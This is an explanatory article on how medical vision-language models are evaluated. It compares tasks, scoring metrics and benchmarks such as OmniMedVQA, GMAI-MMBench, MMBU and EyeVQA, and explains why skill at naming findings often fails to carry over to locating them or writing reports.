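# Evaluating medical vision-language models across clinical tasks, and why skill on one task often fails to carry over to another

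## Medical vision-language models and what it means to generalise across tasks

A medical vision-language model is an AI system that takes medical images and text as input and produces text. A doctor can give it a chest X-ray and ask which disease it shows, where the disease is, or what a written report on the X-ray should contain. Earlier medical AI systems mostly did only one of these tasks. Developers of vision-language models want a single system to do many of them, and hope that training on some tasks will improve its performance on others, including tasks absent from the medical training data. Researchers call this generalisation, but they also use the word for several easier achievements, and a good score on an easier one is weak evidence about the rest.

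### How the model works

*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a review by Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026), describes the three parts that most current systems have. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what is in each part of the image. A connector, which can be as simple as one matrix multiplication, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted vectors and the user's question as one sequence and writes the answer one word or piece of a word at a time.

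The language model receives the image only through the encoder, so it can't recover a detail the encoder loses, such as a faint line at the edge of a lung. This is why image resolution matters. Tu, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI*, resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels for their model, Med-PaLM M. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, used 896 by 896 pixels, sixteen times as many, for MedGemma, Google's open medical model.

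Developers usually build such a model by training a general-purpose base model further on medical images and text, a step called medical adaptation. They vary widely in how much of the model they change. Tu and colleagues updated every weight of PaLM-E, a Google model first developed for robotics. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *MedViLaM*, trained only the connector and left the encoder and language model unchanged.

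A model can be used zero-shot or fine-tuned. In zero-shot use, the tester gives the model an instruction and an image and takes its output as is. In fine-tuning, the tester first trains the model further on labelled examples of the task. A fine-tuned older model can outperform much newer models used zero-shot. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, a dermatologist's account of a small test, Lynch (2026) gave images of 200 biopsied skin lesions to two frontier general models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each picked the right diagnosis out of six for about 42% of the lesions. An image-recognition network from 2015, fine-tuned for about twenty minutes on public dermatology images, was right for 62%.

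"Zero-shot" describes how testers use a model, so a model tested this way may still have been trained on the task. Sellergren and colleagues list chest X-ray classification as zero-shot, although MedGemma's medical adaptation included X-rays from one of the datasets in the test. Tu and colleagues' zero-shot prompts even included a worked example, without its image.

### One X-ray, six tasks

Take a chest X-ray from a patient with fluid between the left lung and the chest wall, a condition called pleural effusion. The main tasks in the literature all apply to it:

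| Task | Request | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Which of these five conditions does the X-ray show? | Pleural effusion |
| Question answering | On which side is the fluid? | The left |
| Detection | Where is the fluid? | A box around it, given as coordinates |
| Segmentation | Which pixels show fluid? | A mask that marks each of them |
| Grading | How large is the effusion? | Moderate |
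| Report writing | What are the findings? | Moderate left pleural effusion. Normal heart size. No fracture. |

A radiologist who can write that report can also handle the other five requests, but a model that can write it may not be able to, partly because the requests provide such different amounts of information. A classification request includes a list of candidate answers, while a report request includes none, so the model has to decide what is worth mentioning and can leave out a finding or invent one.

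Test designers often convert tasks to a closed format, in which the model picks from given options, because the answers are easy to mark. Tu and colleagues turned all their classification tasks into multiple-choice questions. *CrossMed* (Singh, Ujjain and colleagues, 2025) does the same with segmentation by having the model choose among four ready-made masks, three of them wrong. A model could do well at this without being able to draw a mask.

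### Scores and what they mean

Suppose a test has 100 chest X-rays, 10 of them with an effusion. A model flags eight X-rays, six of them correctly. It makes six mistakes (two false alarms and four missed effusions), so its accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 94%. But a program that always answers "no effusion" would get 90%.

F1 exposes that program, because it gives no credit for a correct "no":

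$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}} = \frac{12}{12 + 2 + 4} \approx 0.67$$

A program that always answers "no" has an F1 of 0. When a test covers several diseases, researchers often average the F1 scores of the individual diseases and call the result macro F1. Some authors multiply it by 100.

Boxes and masks need a different measure, intersection over union (IoU). It divides the area that the model's box shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. Two equal squares that overlap by half have an IoU of 0.33. Xu and colleagues count a box as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5, so they would count this overlap as a miss.

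Chance level is the score expected from random choice, which is 25% on questions with four options and 50% on yes/no questions. An accuracy of 55% can therefore be respectable on a four-option test but nearly worthless on a yes/no test. Some evaluators rescale scores so that chance becomes zero.

### From single-purpose classifiers to general models

Before 2023, the typical medical AI system performed a single task. Tu and colleagues give the example of a program that reads mammograms as well as any other system but cannot take account of the patient's records or an MRI scan, and can only choose its answers from a fixed list. Mehmood and colleagues recount that from about 2020, researchers trained image and text encoders together on X-rays and their reports, while others built models specifically to write reports. In 2023, Tu and colleagues at Google presented Med-PaLM M as, to their knowledge,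 the first single model to handle such a range of medical data and tasks. They also assembled a test suite, MultiMedBench, with 14 tasks from 12 datasets. (Xu and colleagues use the same name for a different suite.) Four of the tasks involve only text. The other ten cover classification, questions about images, and chest X-ray reports, and none requires the model to mark a region of an image with a box or a mask.

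Tu and colleagues found comparable earlier results from specialist systems for 12 of the 14 tasks. The best of three sizes of Med-PaLM M beat the specialist on five of them. That is a strong result for one set of weights, but the model had trained on all 14 tasks, so the result is evidence of versatility and gives very little indication of how the model would do on a new task.

Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, came next. Google released MedGemma in July 2025. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the next version could also draw boxes around anatomical structures, process whole CT and MRI volumes, and compare a patient's chest X-rays over time. In *OpenMedQ*, Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and Gevaert (2026) trained a model on about 3.35 million samples from 14 open datasets. Mohta and Golden (2026) announced a successor to MedGemma in *Introducing MedGemma 2* on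 3 December 2026. In *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*, Faisal (2026) reports that it can also call outside tools, for example to query a patient's records.

General frontier models now accept medical images, but they do not always outperform specialised models. *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models* (2026) compares several of them with a specialised 4-billion-parameter model on medical video from hospitals outside its training data. The smaller model scored highest on every measure. For localisation in one of the video collections, it reached an IoU of 0.725, while the best commercial model, GPT-6 Luna, reached 0.370.

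### Two meanings of "task"

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Medical Imaging*, sorted 106 medical datasets by modality (the kind of image), body part and task. Their 13 tasks are mostly families of labels, such as cancer, COVID and severity level, and their main experiments use only multiple-choice questions. Singh and colleagues adopt the same three-way scheme but treat a task as a form of output, either classification or segmentation.

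If a tester switches from asking about effusions on the example X-ray to asking about lung cancer, Cai and colleagues would see a new task, but Singh and colleagues would not. If the tester asks for an outline of the effusion instead of its name, Singh and colleagues would see a new task, though the label family stays the same. Tu and colleagues count tasks by dataset and target, so masses and calcifications in one collection of mammograms make two tasks. The number of tasks in a paper's abstract therefore means little unless the reader knows what was counted as a task. A full description of a task has to state both what the model must decide and the form its answer must take.

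### Four kinds of novelty

Suppose a model has learned to name effusions on chest X-rays from hospital A. A tester could then try it on any of these:

- New images from a known source: X-rays of other patients at hospital A.
- A new dataset: chest X-rays from hospital B, with the same question.
- A new pairing of modality and body part: a chest CT, when all the CT scans in training showed the brain.
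- A new task: a request for a box around the effusion, when training included no boxes.

A model's score can vary widely even on a single task. Sellergren and colleagues tested the smaller MedGemma model on two sets of X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection that also supplied training data. Its macro F1 for the same five conditions was 88.9 on the first set and 40.5 on the second. Radiologists had checked the labels of the first set, so the gap may reflect differences in the labels as well as in the choice of cases.

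A new hospital has different scanners and patients, and often different labelling habits. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, studied transfer between two public chest X-ray collections and concluded that competence under one test protocol can hide failures that appear when the data source changes. Transfer can also succeed. In *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models*, training on a broad set of video tasks gave 61.6% accuracy on multiple-choice questions from an unseen hospital, compared with 18.2% for an earlier model. Further training helped some tasks more than others. It more than doubled the localisation score on another unseen collection, but most recognition scores from unseen hospitals did not change significantly.

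Much of what authors call generalisation is generalisation to new datasets. Sellergren and colleagues use "out-of-distribution tasks" to mean data sources that were not in MedGemma's training data, but one of those tasks, naming findings on chest X-rays, was not new to the model. *MedGround* (2026) uses "zero-shot generalization" to describe a model that was trained to locate things in medical images and then did so on an unseen dataset.

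A change of dataset can also hide a change of modality. *MedProb* (2026) reports experiments with probes, small classifiers that predict an answer from a model's internal vectors. On one radiology dataset of yes/no questions, a probe trained on other radiology questions scored 75%, while a probe trained on pathology questions scored 57%. The underlying model scored 78% when asked the questions directly. The 57% score therefore reflects what the probe learned from pathology and is not evidence that the model lacked radiology knowledge.

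Results are erratic when models are tested on new pairings of imaging type with body part or task. Cai and colleagues trained a general model on lung X-rays and brain CT scans and tested it on brain X-rays. In one experiment accuracy rose from 49% to 81%. In another experiment described the same way, it ended at 52%, the same as a control model trained on unrelated images. Xu and colleagues' model had learned localisation mostly on X-rays, and they fine-tuned it for several other modalities with 20 labelled examples per disease. It then placed 86% of its boxes correctly in one collection of skin photographs and none in a collection of lung nodules on CT. They suggest that CT looks too unlike ordinary pictures and that the nodules are too small. Target size probably explains a good part of the difference, since a skin lesion tends to fill much of its photograph.

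MedGemma did poorly on a task its training had not covered. It scored 88.9 at naming chest conditions, but its IoU was 0.03 when Sellergren and colleagues tested it on drawing boxes around anatomical structures. A larger version that had been trained on such boxes reached only 0.16.

The best-known positive claims come from Tu and colleagues, but most of them involve tasks that are less new than the phrase "novel tasks" suggests. Med-PaLM M had never trained on tuberculosis as a label, yet it correctly classified 87.7% of 138 chest X-rays for signs of the disease, compared with 92.6% for a specialist system. The difference is about seven X-rays, and answering "no" every time would have scored 58%. But the model had already trained on chest X-rays and on choosing labels for them. In a second test, it wrote reports from two views of the chest after training on single views, which changes the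 input but not the task.

Tu and colleagues' third test comes closest to a genuinely new task. They retrained the model without chest X-ray classification. Its reports got slightly worse on every measure (micro F1 over 14 findings fell from 53.6 to 52.9), which they took as a sign that training on classification helps report writing. The retrained model could still classify X-rays, with a macro F1 of 44.0 against 36.8 for the version trained on classification, but it did worse on a measure of how well it ranks cases. Some skill clearly carried over from writing reports to choosing labels. However, reports name the same abnormalities that the classification task covers, so the model had to change little more than the form of its answer.

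## Choosing the tasks: what broad benchmarks cover and how models score on them

Report writing and X-ray classification are closely related, so testing how far skill carries over requires tasks that differ more. Testers compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of images, questions and reference answers, and the range of tasks depends on what its builders included. The broadest medical benchmarks draw on hundreds of datasets, but most of those datasets test the same ability, naming something in an image. The number of datasets is therefore a poor guide to how well a benchmark can test transfer.

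### The choices in building a benchmark

Expert labels are expensive, so most benchmark designers reuse datasets that other researchers made for other purposes and turn the labels into questions. They have a lot of freedom in how they do this. Given a CT scan with an outlined tumour, a designer can ask the model to identify the outlined region, choose which of several boxes contains the tumour, or give the coordinates of a box around it.

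The source of the images matters too. *OmniMedVQA* (Hu, Li and colleagues) avoided pictures from journal articles, because publication can compress them and they may look quite unlike what clinicians see. *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) left out datasets that developers often use to train medical models, since a high score on those could reflect familiarity with the data.

In a closed format, much of a question's difficulty depends on the distractors, or wrong answers, which designers choose in different ways. Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write them. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *GMAI-MMBench*, picked them at random from a pool of labels. An example in Chen and colleagues' slides has an endoscopy image with the options ulcerative colitis, pylorus, esophagitis and polyp. The pylorus is the outlet of the stomach, not a disease, so if the question is about disease, a model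 can rule that option out without studying the image. Shao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *EyeVQA*, preferred wrong answers from related diseases or neighbouring grades of severity, which should be harder to eliminate.

Designers also have to decide what to publish. If the questions and answers are public, anyone can repeat the test, but developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Keeping them private guards against this, but outsiders then can't scrutinise them. Licences can also restrict what designers publish. For datasets that forbid redistribution, Shao and colleagues release only the questions and image identifiers, and users have to get the images from the original source.

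D'Cunha and colleagues store up to 13 attributes per item, including the image's modality, stain, body part, original dataset and the institution that acquired it. Without such records, a tester who sees a low score can't tell whether it comes from one hospital, one kind of microscope or the task itself. The records are much easier to collect while building a benchmark than to reconstruct afterwards.

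### The older question sets

For years, three small datasets dominated the evaluation of medical question answering. The image and question counts below come from Hu and colleagues, the sources from D'Cunha and colleagues, and the official test set sizes from *Multi-Modal Explainable Medical AI Assistant for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2025).

| Set | Images | Questions | Source of the images | Test questions |
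|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 315 | 3,515 | Radiology teaching cases from MedPix | 451 |
| SLAKE | 642 | 14,028 | Three public radiology datasets | 1,061 in English, 1,033 in Chinese |
| PathVQA | 4,998 | 32,799 | Pathology textbooks and an online image library | 6,761 |

VQA-RAD and SLAKE contain only CT, MRI and X-ray images, so neither can measure how well a model interprets skin, eye or microscopy images. VQA-RAD covers the head, chest and abdomen, and SLAKE adds the neck and pelvis.

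VQA-RAD's test set is also small, with only 451 questions. If a model answers 60% of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.5 percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is larger, because the set has about eleven questions per image and a model that misreads an image may get several of them wrong. Many published differences between models on this set are probably too small to show which model is better.

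### Many datasets, few kinds of task

Hu and colleagues built OmniMedVQA as a broader benchmark, using 73 medical classification datasets that cover 12 modalities and more than 20 body regions. They wrote question templates for each dataset. For a set of lymphoma images with three disease labels, for example, they wrote a question about the specific diagnosis. They also used other known facts about a dataset. Every image in a COVID CT collection is a CT scan of the lungs, so they could ask about its modality and organ. They sampled less heavily from templates with many images, had GPT-3.5 rephrase the questions and supply wrong options, then checked the results by hand. This produced 127,995 questions about 118,010 images.

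These questions each have two to four options and fall into five types. About 57% are about diagnosis, 31% are about the modality or anatomy, and only 2% are about the severity of a lesion. No question requires a model to locate anything or to write more than a short answer. The 73 datasets therefore cover a wide range of images but a narrow range of tasks, as one would expect since all of them were originally classification datasets.

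Even so, the five types differ enough to separate models. InstructBLIP, a general model that Hu and colleagues tested, recognised the modality 71% of the time but diagnosed only 34% of cases correctly, when chance was 28%. Its overall accuracy of 42% understates the first ability and overstates the second. Scores also depended on how the answer was read out. BLIP-2, the best of their 12 models, scored 51% when they matched its written reply to the options, and 33% when they took the option the model gave the highest probability.

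Chen and colleagues went further with GMAI-MMBench by including datasets made for detection and segmentation. *Vision Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports 284 datasets in 38 modalities (the project page lists 285 and 39) and describes how the benchmark was built in three steps. Chen and colleagues first standardised the labels with a medical vocabulary, so that "AMD" in one dataset and "age-related macular degeneration" in another became the same label. They then arranged the labels in a tree that lets a user select, for example, only fundus photographs (images of the back of the eye) from the ophthalmology department. Finally, they generated multiple-choice questions, checked them by hand and kept about 26,000, some about the whole image and others about a marked region.

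Ten of the 18 clinical tasks in GMAI-MMBench involve recognising a structure, and they differ in whether it is bone, muscle, nervous tissue, blood vessels, cells, microorganisms, or organs in one of four parts of the body. Although the benchmark covers many subjects, the model always answers by choosing from given options.

Subjects do matter, though. These are some of the scores that Chen and colleagues report for GPT-4o, the best of the 50 models they tested in 2024:

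| GMAI-MMBench task | GPT-4o | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous tissue | 75.3% | 24.8% |
| Disease diagnosis | 61.5% | 26.7% |
| Attribute recognition | 38.3% | 38.2% |
| Severity grading | 33.9% | 32.4% |
| Surgeon action recognition | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| All 18 tasks (test set) | 54.0% | 25.9% |

GPT-4o's overall score of 54% averages good results on some tasks with results no better than guessing on at least three. It could often name a disease but could not say how severe one was, although both tasks had the same closed format.

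Current models score much higher on these benchmarks. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sage-Med* that their own medical model, Sage-Med-Preview, scores 95.5% on OmniMedVQA and about 71% on the GMAI-MMBench test set. The OmniMedVQA score leaves little room to distinguish good models from better ones. It may also overstate ability, since the developers drew their training data from more than 200 public medical datasets and warn that training data can overlap with public tests. OmniMedVQA scores from different papers may not be directly comparable either, because some evaluators use only the open-access part, which has 42 of the 73 datasets according to *Multi-Modal Explainable Medical AI Assistant for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*.

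*Sage-Med* also shows how scores change when a suite includes more forms of answer. Its suite has 238 tasks from 74 benchmarks, 13 of them private. On five broad image benchmarks, including OmniMedVQA and GMAI-MMBench, 68 models averaged 63%. The average fell to 40% on 15 benchmarks that each cover a single modality or body region, and to 5.6% on MedSG-Bench, which requires the model to draw a box on the image. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 64% on MedSG-Bench and Sage-Med-Preview reached 31%, so some current systems can do this task, but most can't. Testing on the broad benchmarks alone would not have revealed this weakness.

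When Tu and colleagues assembled MultiMedBench in 2023, they criticised an earlier suite of 19 datasets for consisting mainly of classification tasks. MultiMedBench has only 12 datasets, but they include report writing and the identification of genetic variants from sequencing data presented as images. This arguably makes it the broader suite for studying transfer between tasks.

### How MMBU was built

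MMBU, by D'Cunha and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere, is the largest of these benchmarks. It came out in June 2026, and a revision added models from the autumn. It draws on 410 datasets covering 11 modalities and 35 submodalities, such as phase-contrast microscopy. Unlike most medical benchmarks, it includes many laboratory images as well as non-human specimens.

A committee of two clinicians, two laboratory scientists and two bioinformaticians first drew up a taxonomy of specialties, modalities and anatomy. Experts then searched for datasets in each category with a clear licence, sharp images and labels made by humans, and found 122. To cover the gaps, the team had an AI agent search public repositories and four people verify what it found. This added about 1,200 candidates. Five experts removed those with missing annotations, corrupted files or unclear licences. That left 440, from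 which the team chose 410.

The datasets feed four families of tasks:

- Whole-image classification, in which the model names what the image shows.
- Classification of a region marked by a box.
- Classification of a region marked by a mask.
- Detection, in which the model gets the name of a target and has to supply its box.

D'Cunha and colleagues call the two middle families grounded classification. Each family has a closed and an open version, which makes eight configurations. In closed detection the model picks one of several boxes it is given, and in open detection it writes the box's coordinates.

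Of MMBU's 410 datasets, 250 were made for classification, 84 for segmentation and 76 for detection. However, no configuration requires the model to draw a mask, because the segmentation datasets are used to supply outlines of regions for the model to name. So 334 datasets test only naming, and the evidence on locating things comes from the 76 detection datasets. MMBU also has no report writing, measurement or comparison of images over time. It is a broad test of perception, as its designers intended, and its average does not measure general medical ability.

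The questions come from templates in three versions. One has no context, one states the modality, and in the third, annotators fill in details such as the specimen, stain and body part. They were told to avoid disease names and any hint of malignancy so that the wording would not give away the answer. Three experts then reviewed the datasets, templates and metadata. Expertise varied widely among the eight annotators. One had 12 years of experience in surgery and one had 10 in clinical pathology, while the other six were biomedical engineers and informaticians with one to five years.

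Finally, the team set aside a "hard set" of 12,465 open questions. They published 3,162 of these with answers and kept 9,303 private.

### What models scored on MMBU

The main comparison scores 21 models by F1. Each question has one right answer, so a wrong reply counts as one false alarm and one miss, and F1 is roughly equal to the share of questions answered correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest in all eight configurations.

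| Task family | Random choice, closed | Average of 21 models, closed | Opus 5, closed | Opus 5, open | Average gap, closed minus open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image classification | 0.199 | 0.308 | 0.478 | 0.128 | 0.241 |
| Region marked by box | 0.162 | 0.215 | 0.325 | 0.247 | 0.077 |
| Region marked by mask | 0.183 | 0.300 | 0.418 | 0.086 | 0.245 |
| Detection | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.203 | 0.143 | 0.040 |

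The best model named the content of fewer than half the images when given about five options, and about one in eight when given none. Averaged over the three classification families and all 21 models, closed scores are about 0.19 higher than open scores.

The gap between scores on closed and open questions measures the combined effect of removing the answer options and changing the marking, and the table doesn't separate the two. Some of the gap surely arises because models can recognise the right answer when they see it but can't come up with it themselves. Some must also come from the scoring. A closed question has one correct letter, while an open question about the same image can have several defensible answers at different levels of detail. Another language model judges whether the open reply means the same as the reference label, and D'Cunha and colleagues told that judge to be strict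 about matters such as negation, side of the body and diagnostic specificity. A reply of "pneumonia" might well fail if the label says "viral pneumonia".

The small gap for detection has a duller explanation. Closed scores were already so low that they had little room to fall.

In closed detection, only Opus 5 beat the 0.172 expected from picking a box at random. The other 20 models scored below that, and the open general model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.006. An inability to interpret the images can't explain this, since a model could still guess. One likely cause is that many models did not answer in the required form, perhaps giving their own coordinates instead of choosing a letter. The scoring program marks a reply wrong if it finds no valid option label. Distractor boxes that look more plausible than the correct one could also pull a score below chance, but this is unlikely to explain a score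 as low as 0.006.

D'Cunha and colleagues ran a second evaluation that supports this reading. They gave eight models the full-context versions of the questions, about 25,000, and prompted them for structured reasoning. They also changed the judge for open answers and reported accuracy. The table shows five of the models, with the closed score first and the open score second.

| Task family | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | Opus 5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
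|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.580 / 0.322 | 0.469 / 0.283 | 0.534 / 0.228 | 0.533 / 0.272 | 0.468 / 0.169 |
| Region marked by box | 0.468 / 0.326 | 0.437 / 0.284 | 0.405 / 0.247 | 0.342 / 0.269 | 0.325 / 0.141 |
| Region marked by mask | 0.557 / 0.517 | 0.540 / 0.495 | 0.514 / 0.423 | 0.496 / 0.345 | 0.483 / 0.334 |
| Detection | 0.612 / 0.243 | 0.598 / 0.296 | 0.591 / 0.229 | 0.488 / 0.140 | 0.243 / 0.013 |
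| Mean of all eight scores | 0.453 | 0.425 | 0.396 | 0.361 | 0.272 |

Opus 5 scored 0.203 on closed detection in the first evaluation and 0.488 in this one. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the prompts, the context, the selection of questions or the scoring. All eight models now beat the earlier chance level of 0.172, although chance may not be exactly the same for this selection. Closed detection had looked like by far the worst closed task in the first evaluation, but the three strongest models in the table now score higher on it than on any of the other seven configurations. Open detection is still hard. Opus 5.5 picks the right box 61% of the time but writes an acceptable one (an IoU of at least 0.5) only 24% of the time.

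A model's scores on individual tasks are more informative than its mean score. GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-27B score almost the same on closed whole-image classification (0.469 and 0.468), but on open detection they score 0.296 and 0.013, a gap that their classification scores don't predict. The top model also differs between choosing a box (Opus 5.5) and drawing one (GPT-6 Astra).

On the hard set, the three best models were Opus 5.5 (0.370 on public items and 0.336 on private ones), GPT-6 Astra (0.348 and 0.304) and GPT-6.1 Sol (0.338 and 0.298). All nine models with results did worse on the private items. Exposure to some of the public material in training could explain this, but the private items also include images from sources with restrictive licences and may be harder. D'Cunha and colleagues warn against reading the difference as a measure of difficulty, and because the public and private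 images differ, it is also weak evidence of contamination. The scores are from 1 October 2026 and include no Gemini or GPT-6.2-generation models.

### What MMBU scores say about transfer

Very little can be inferred about transfer from a detection score alone. Transfer means that learning one task improved performance on another. A low detection score might mean that a model's skill at naming things did not help it locate them, but it might also mean that the model never had the naming skill, or that it found the target and gave the position in the wrong format. A high score might come from direct training on detection. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing versions of a model that differ in what they were trained on, and for most of the 21 models, only the developers know what the training included.

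Label noise can also make it look as if a model's skill failed to transfer. MMBU takes its reference answers from 410 groups of annotators, who followed different conventions and made mistakes at different rates. Three reviewers can catch a mislabelled dataset, but they are unlikely to have re-diagnosed tens of thousands of images. If 15% of the labels are wrong in one task and 5% in another, even a perfect model will score ten points lower on the first.

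D'Cunha and colleagues did check whether the questions need the image, by running five open models with and without it. They used an older protocol, so the numbers don't match the tables above. Without images, average closed F1 was 0.182, close to the 0.180 for random choice, which suggests that closed questions generally do need the image. Models varied, though, with InternVL3.5-8B reaching 0.226 from text alone and MedGemma 4B only 0.110. The results on open questions were more worrying. OctoMed-7B, a medical model, scored 0.048 with the image and 0.045 without it, so its few correct answers mostly didn't depend on the image.

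### Adapted models and their base models on MMBU

MMBU includes several medical models together with their base models, and this comes closer to a test of transfer, because medical adaptation is the main thing that differs within each pair. D'Cunha and colleagues compared how adaptation changed scores on PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE with how it changed scores on the matching parts of MMBU. Every adapted model improved on the older sets. The results on MMBU were mixed:

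| Adapted model | Base model | Older question sets | Matching parts of MMBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoMed-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Better | Better |
| MedGemma | Gemma 3 4B | Better | About the same |
| Lingshu-7B and 32B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32B | Better | Worse |

The adapted models may have been trained on the training portions of the older sets, which often appear in medical training data. D'Cunha and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation but say that their comparison can't isolate it. MMBU also differs from the older sets in question style and image sources. *Sage-Med* offers some independent support for this explanation. Lingshu and ClinFusion, two model families from the same developer, averaged 75.7% on the same three question sets, almost 15 points above the mean of all models. Their lead shrank to 4.5 points on the 15 specialised benchmarks, which include PathVQA.

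Adaptation looks worse on some parts of MMBU than on others, and the analyses don't always agree. In the main comparison of all 21 models, MedGemma 4B beat its base model on all three closed classification families, including by 0.079 on regions marked by masks. Lingshu-32B was slightly ahead of its base model on whole images (0.333 against 0.320), while Lingshu-7B was far behind (0.150 against 0.249). When D'Cunha and colleagues split the results by biomedical domain instead, Lingshu-32B fell below its base model in most domains and Lingshu-7B came out a little ahead overall. The general finding that gains on the older sets don't guarantee gains elsewhere therefore deserves more weight than conclusions about any one model.

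When adapted models were compared with their base models question by question, most comparisons were ties. MedGemma 4B won 18.7% and lost 13.4%, OctoMed-7B won 15.5% and lost 9.9%, and Lingshu-32B won 13.8% and lost 12.4%. Only about half of the adapted models outperformed their base models. Those trained on more data tended to win more often (R² = 0.41), but this is only suggestive because there are so few pairs and they also differ in size and training method.

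The comparison with the older sets tests the models on a new dataset rather than a new task. Answering questions about pathology slides is already familiar to them, and mainly the slides and the wording are new. If the benefit of adaptation can disappear when the task stays roughly the same, there is less reason to expect it to carry over to a different task.

### From recognition to location within one specialty

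In a benchmark as broad as MMBU, the images change along with the task, because the detection questions use different datasets from most of the classification questions. A narrower benchmark can reduce this problem. EyeVQA, published in September 2026, uses 21 eye datasets and one kind of image, the fundus photograph. Shao and colleagues made 20,000 questions of seven types from these datasets and tested 14 models on them zero-shot. In 44.5% of the questions, the model has to compare several images, which it receives as a single four-panel picture.

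In three of the seven types, the model selects one or more options. In the other four, it judges a statement true or false, puts four images in order (for instance by severity), locates a landmark such as the centre of the optic disc, or draws a box around a lesion or structure. A point is correct if its distance from the true position is within 5% of the image's width or height. The score for boxes is their average IoU. The table shows scores out of 100 for six of the models.

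| Model | Pick one of four | True or false | Put in order | Point | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-397B | 60.2 | 76.2 | 55.8 | 70.7 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.4 | 67.3 | 54.6 | 56.5 | 58.1 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 49.6 | 70.2 | 60.0 | 50.7 | 17.0 |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 46.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.7 | 60.1 | 49.5 | 29.0 | 46.2 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 37.6 | 51.6 | 57.4 | 27.9 | 51.8 |
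| Random choice | 25 | 50 | 50 | Under 1 | Near 0 |

None of the 14 models tested could really do the ordering task. Intern-S1-Pro did best, with a score of 60.0, and Shao and colleagues credit it with "strong ordering ability." But their score is a correlation rescaled from its usual range of −1 to 1, so 60 means the model put 60% of the pairs in the right order. A random order would get 50% on average.

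On the other types, the models' scores differ widely and their rankings change from one type to another. MedGemma 4B had the second-best true/false score of all 14 models but the second-worst box score. GLM-4.6V-Flash scored close to chance on true/false statements but drew better boxes than the overall leader. A rough calculation from the published scores gives a correlation across the 14 models of about 0.87 between picking one of four and judging true or false, and about 0.33 between picking one of four and drawing boxes. The correlation between marking points and drawing boxes is approximately zero, although both test location. These figures are imprecise because there are only 14 models, several of them from the same families, but they fit the conclusion of Shao and colleagues that recognition and location are partly separate abilities. They also suggest that "location" may itself be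 too broad a label.

Format may again explain part of the separation. EyeVQA requires boxes as two opposite corners, in fractions of the image size, while MMBU's reference boxes give one corner, a width and a height, in pixels. Developers train their models on different conventions, and a model that answers in the wrong one can score close to zero even if it has found the lesion. MedGemma 1.5, which can draw boxes around anatomical structures, scored 7.5 for boxes on EyeVQA and 0.000 on MMBU's open detection. Either its skill does not extend to these images and targets, or it answered in a format that the tests did not accept. A tester could find out by reading a few dozen of its replies and drawing the boxes on the images.

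## Scoring unlike tasks and combining the scores

Each task has its own scoring rule, and a score depends partly on that rule. For example, a model that finds a lesion but gives the box in the wrong format can score zero. Suppose a model gets an accuracy of 0.80 on yes/no questions, an average IoU of 0.40 on boxes and 0.30 on some measure of report quality. The mean is 0.50, but it has no clear meaning because the scales differ. Guessing earns about 0.50 on yes/no questions and almost nothing on boxes. The practical maximum also differs, since two radiologists rarely draw identical boxes around the same lesion. And if models differ by up to 0.60 on boxes but only 0.10 on yes/no questions, the ranking will depend mostly on the box scores. Mehmood and colleagues kept the results in their review on their original scales and did not pool them.

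### Adjusting for chance

The differences in what guessing earns are the easiest to correct. If *a* is the accuracy and *c* the chance level, the chance-adjusted score is

$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

The chance-corrected score, (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), is 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect model and negative for a model that does worse than chance. An accuracy of 80% on yes/no questions becomes (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60, and 60% on five-option questions becomes (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.50. Correction narrows the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.10. An accuracy of 60% on yes/no questions would score only 0.20.

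The choice of *c* needs some thought when one answer is much more common than the others. In the made-up effusion test described earlier, the model's accuracy was 94%, but always answering "no" gave 90%. The model's adjusted score is 0.88 with *c* = 0.50 and only 0.40 with *c* = 0.90. The second score is less misleading because it measures how much the model improves on always answering "no".

This adjustment aligns only the bottom of the scales, so an adjusted accuracy of 0.50 and an IoU of 0.50 still don't represent equal skill. If two experts have done the same task, an evaluator can roughly align the top as well by replacing the 1 in the denominator with the score one expert gets when marked against the other.

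### Scoring written reports

Reports are the hardest output to score, because many different texts can be correct. Take the reference report from the earlier example: "Moderate left pleural effusion. Normal heart size. No fracture." Here are two made-up candidates:

- Candidate A: "Moderate right pleural effusion. Normal heart size. No fracture."
- Candidate B: "There is a medium-sized collection of fluid in the left pleural space. The heart is not enlarged. No fracture is seen."

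A has the effusion on the wrong side, which could lead a doctor to put a needle into the wrong side of the chest. B is correct.

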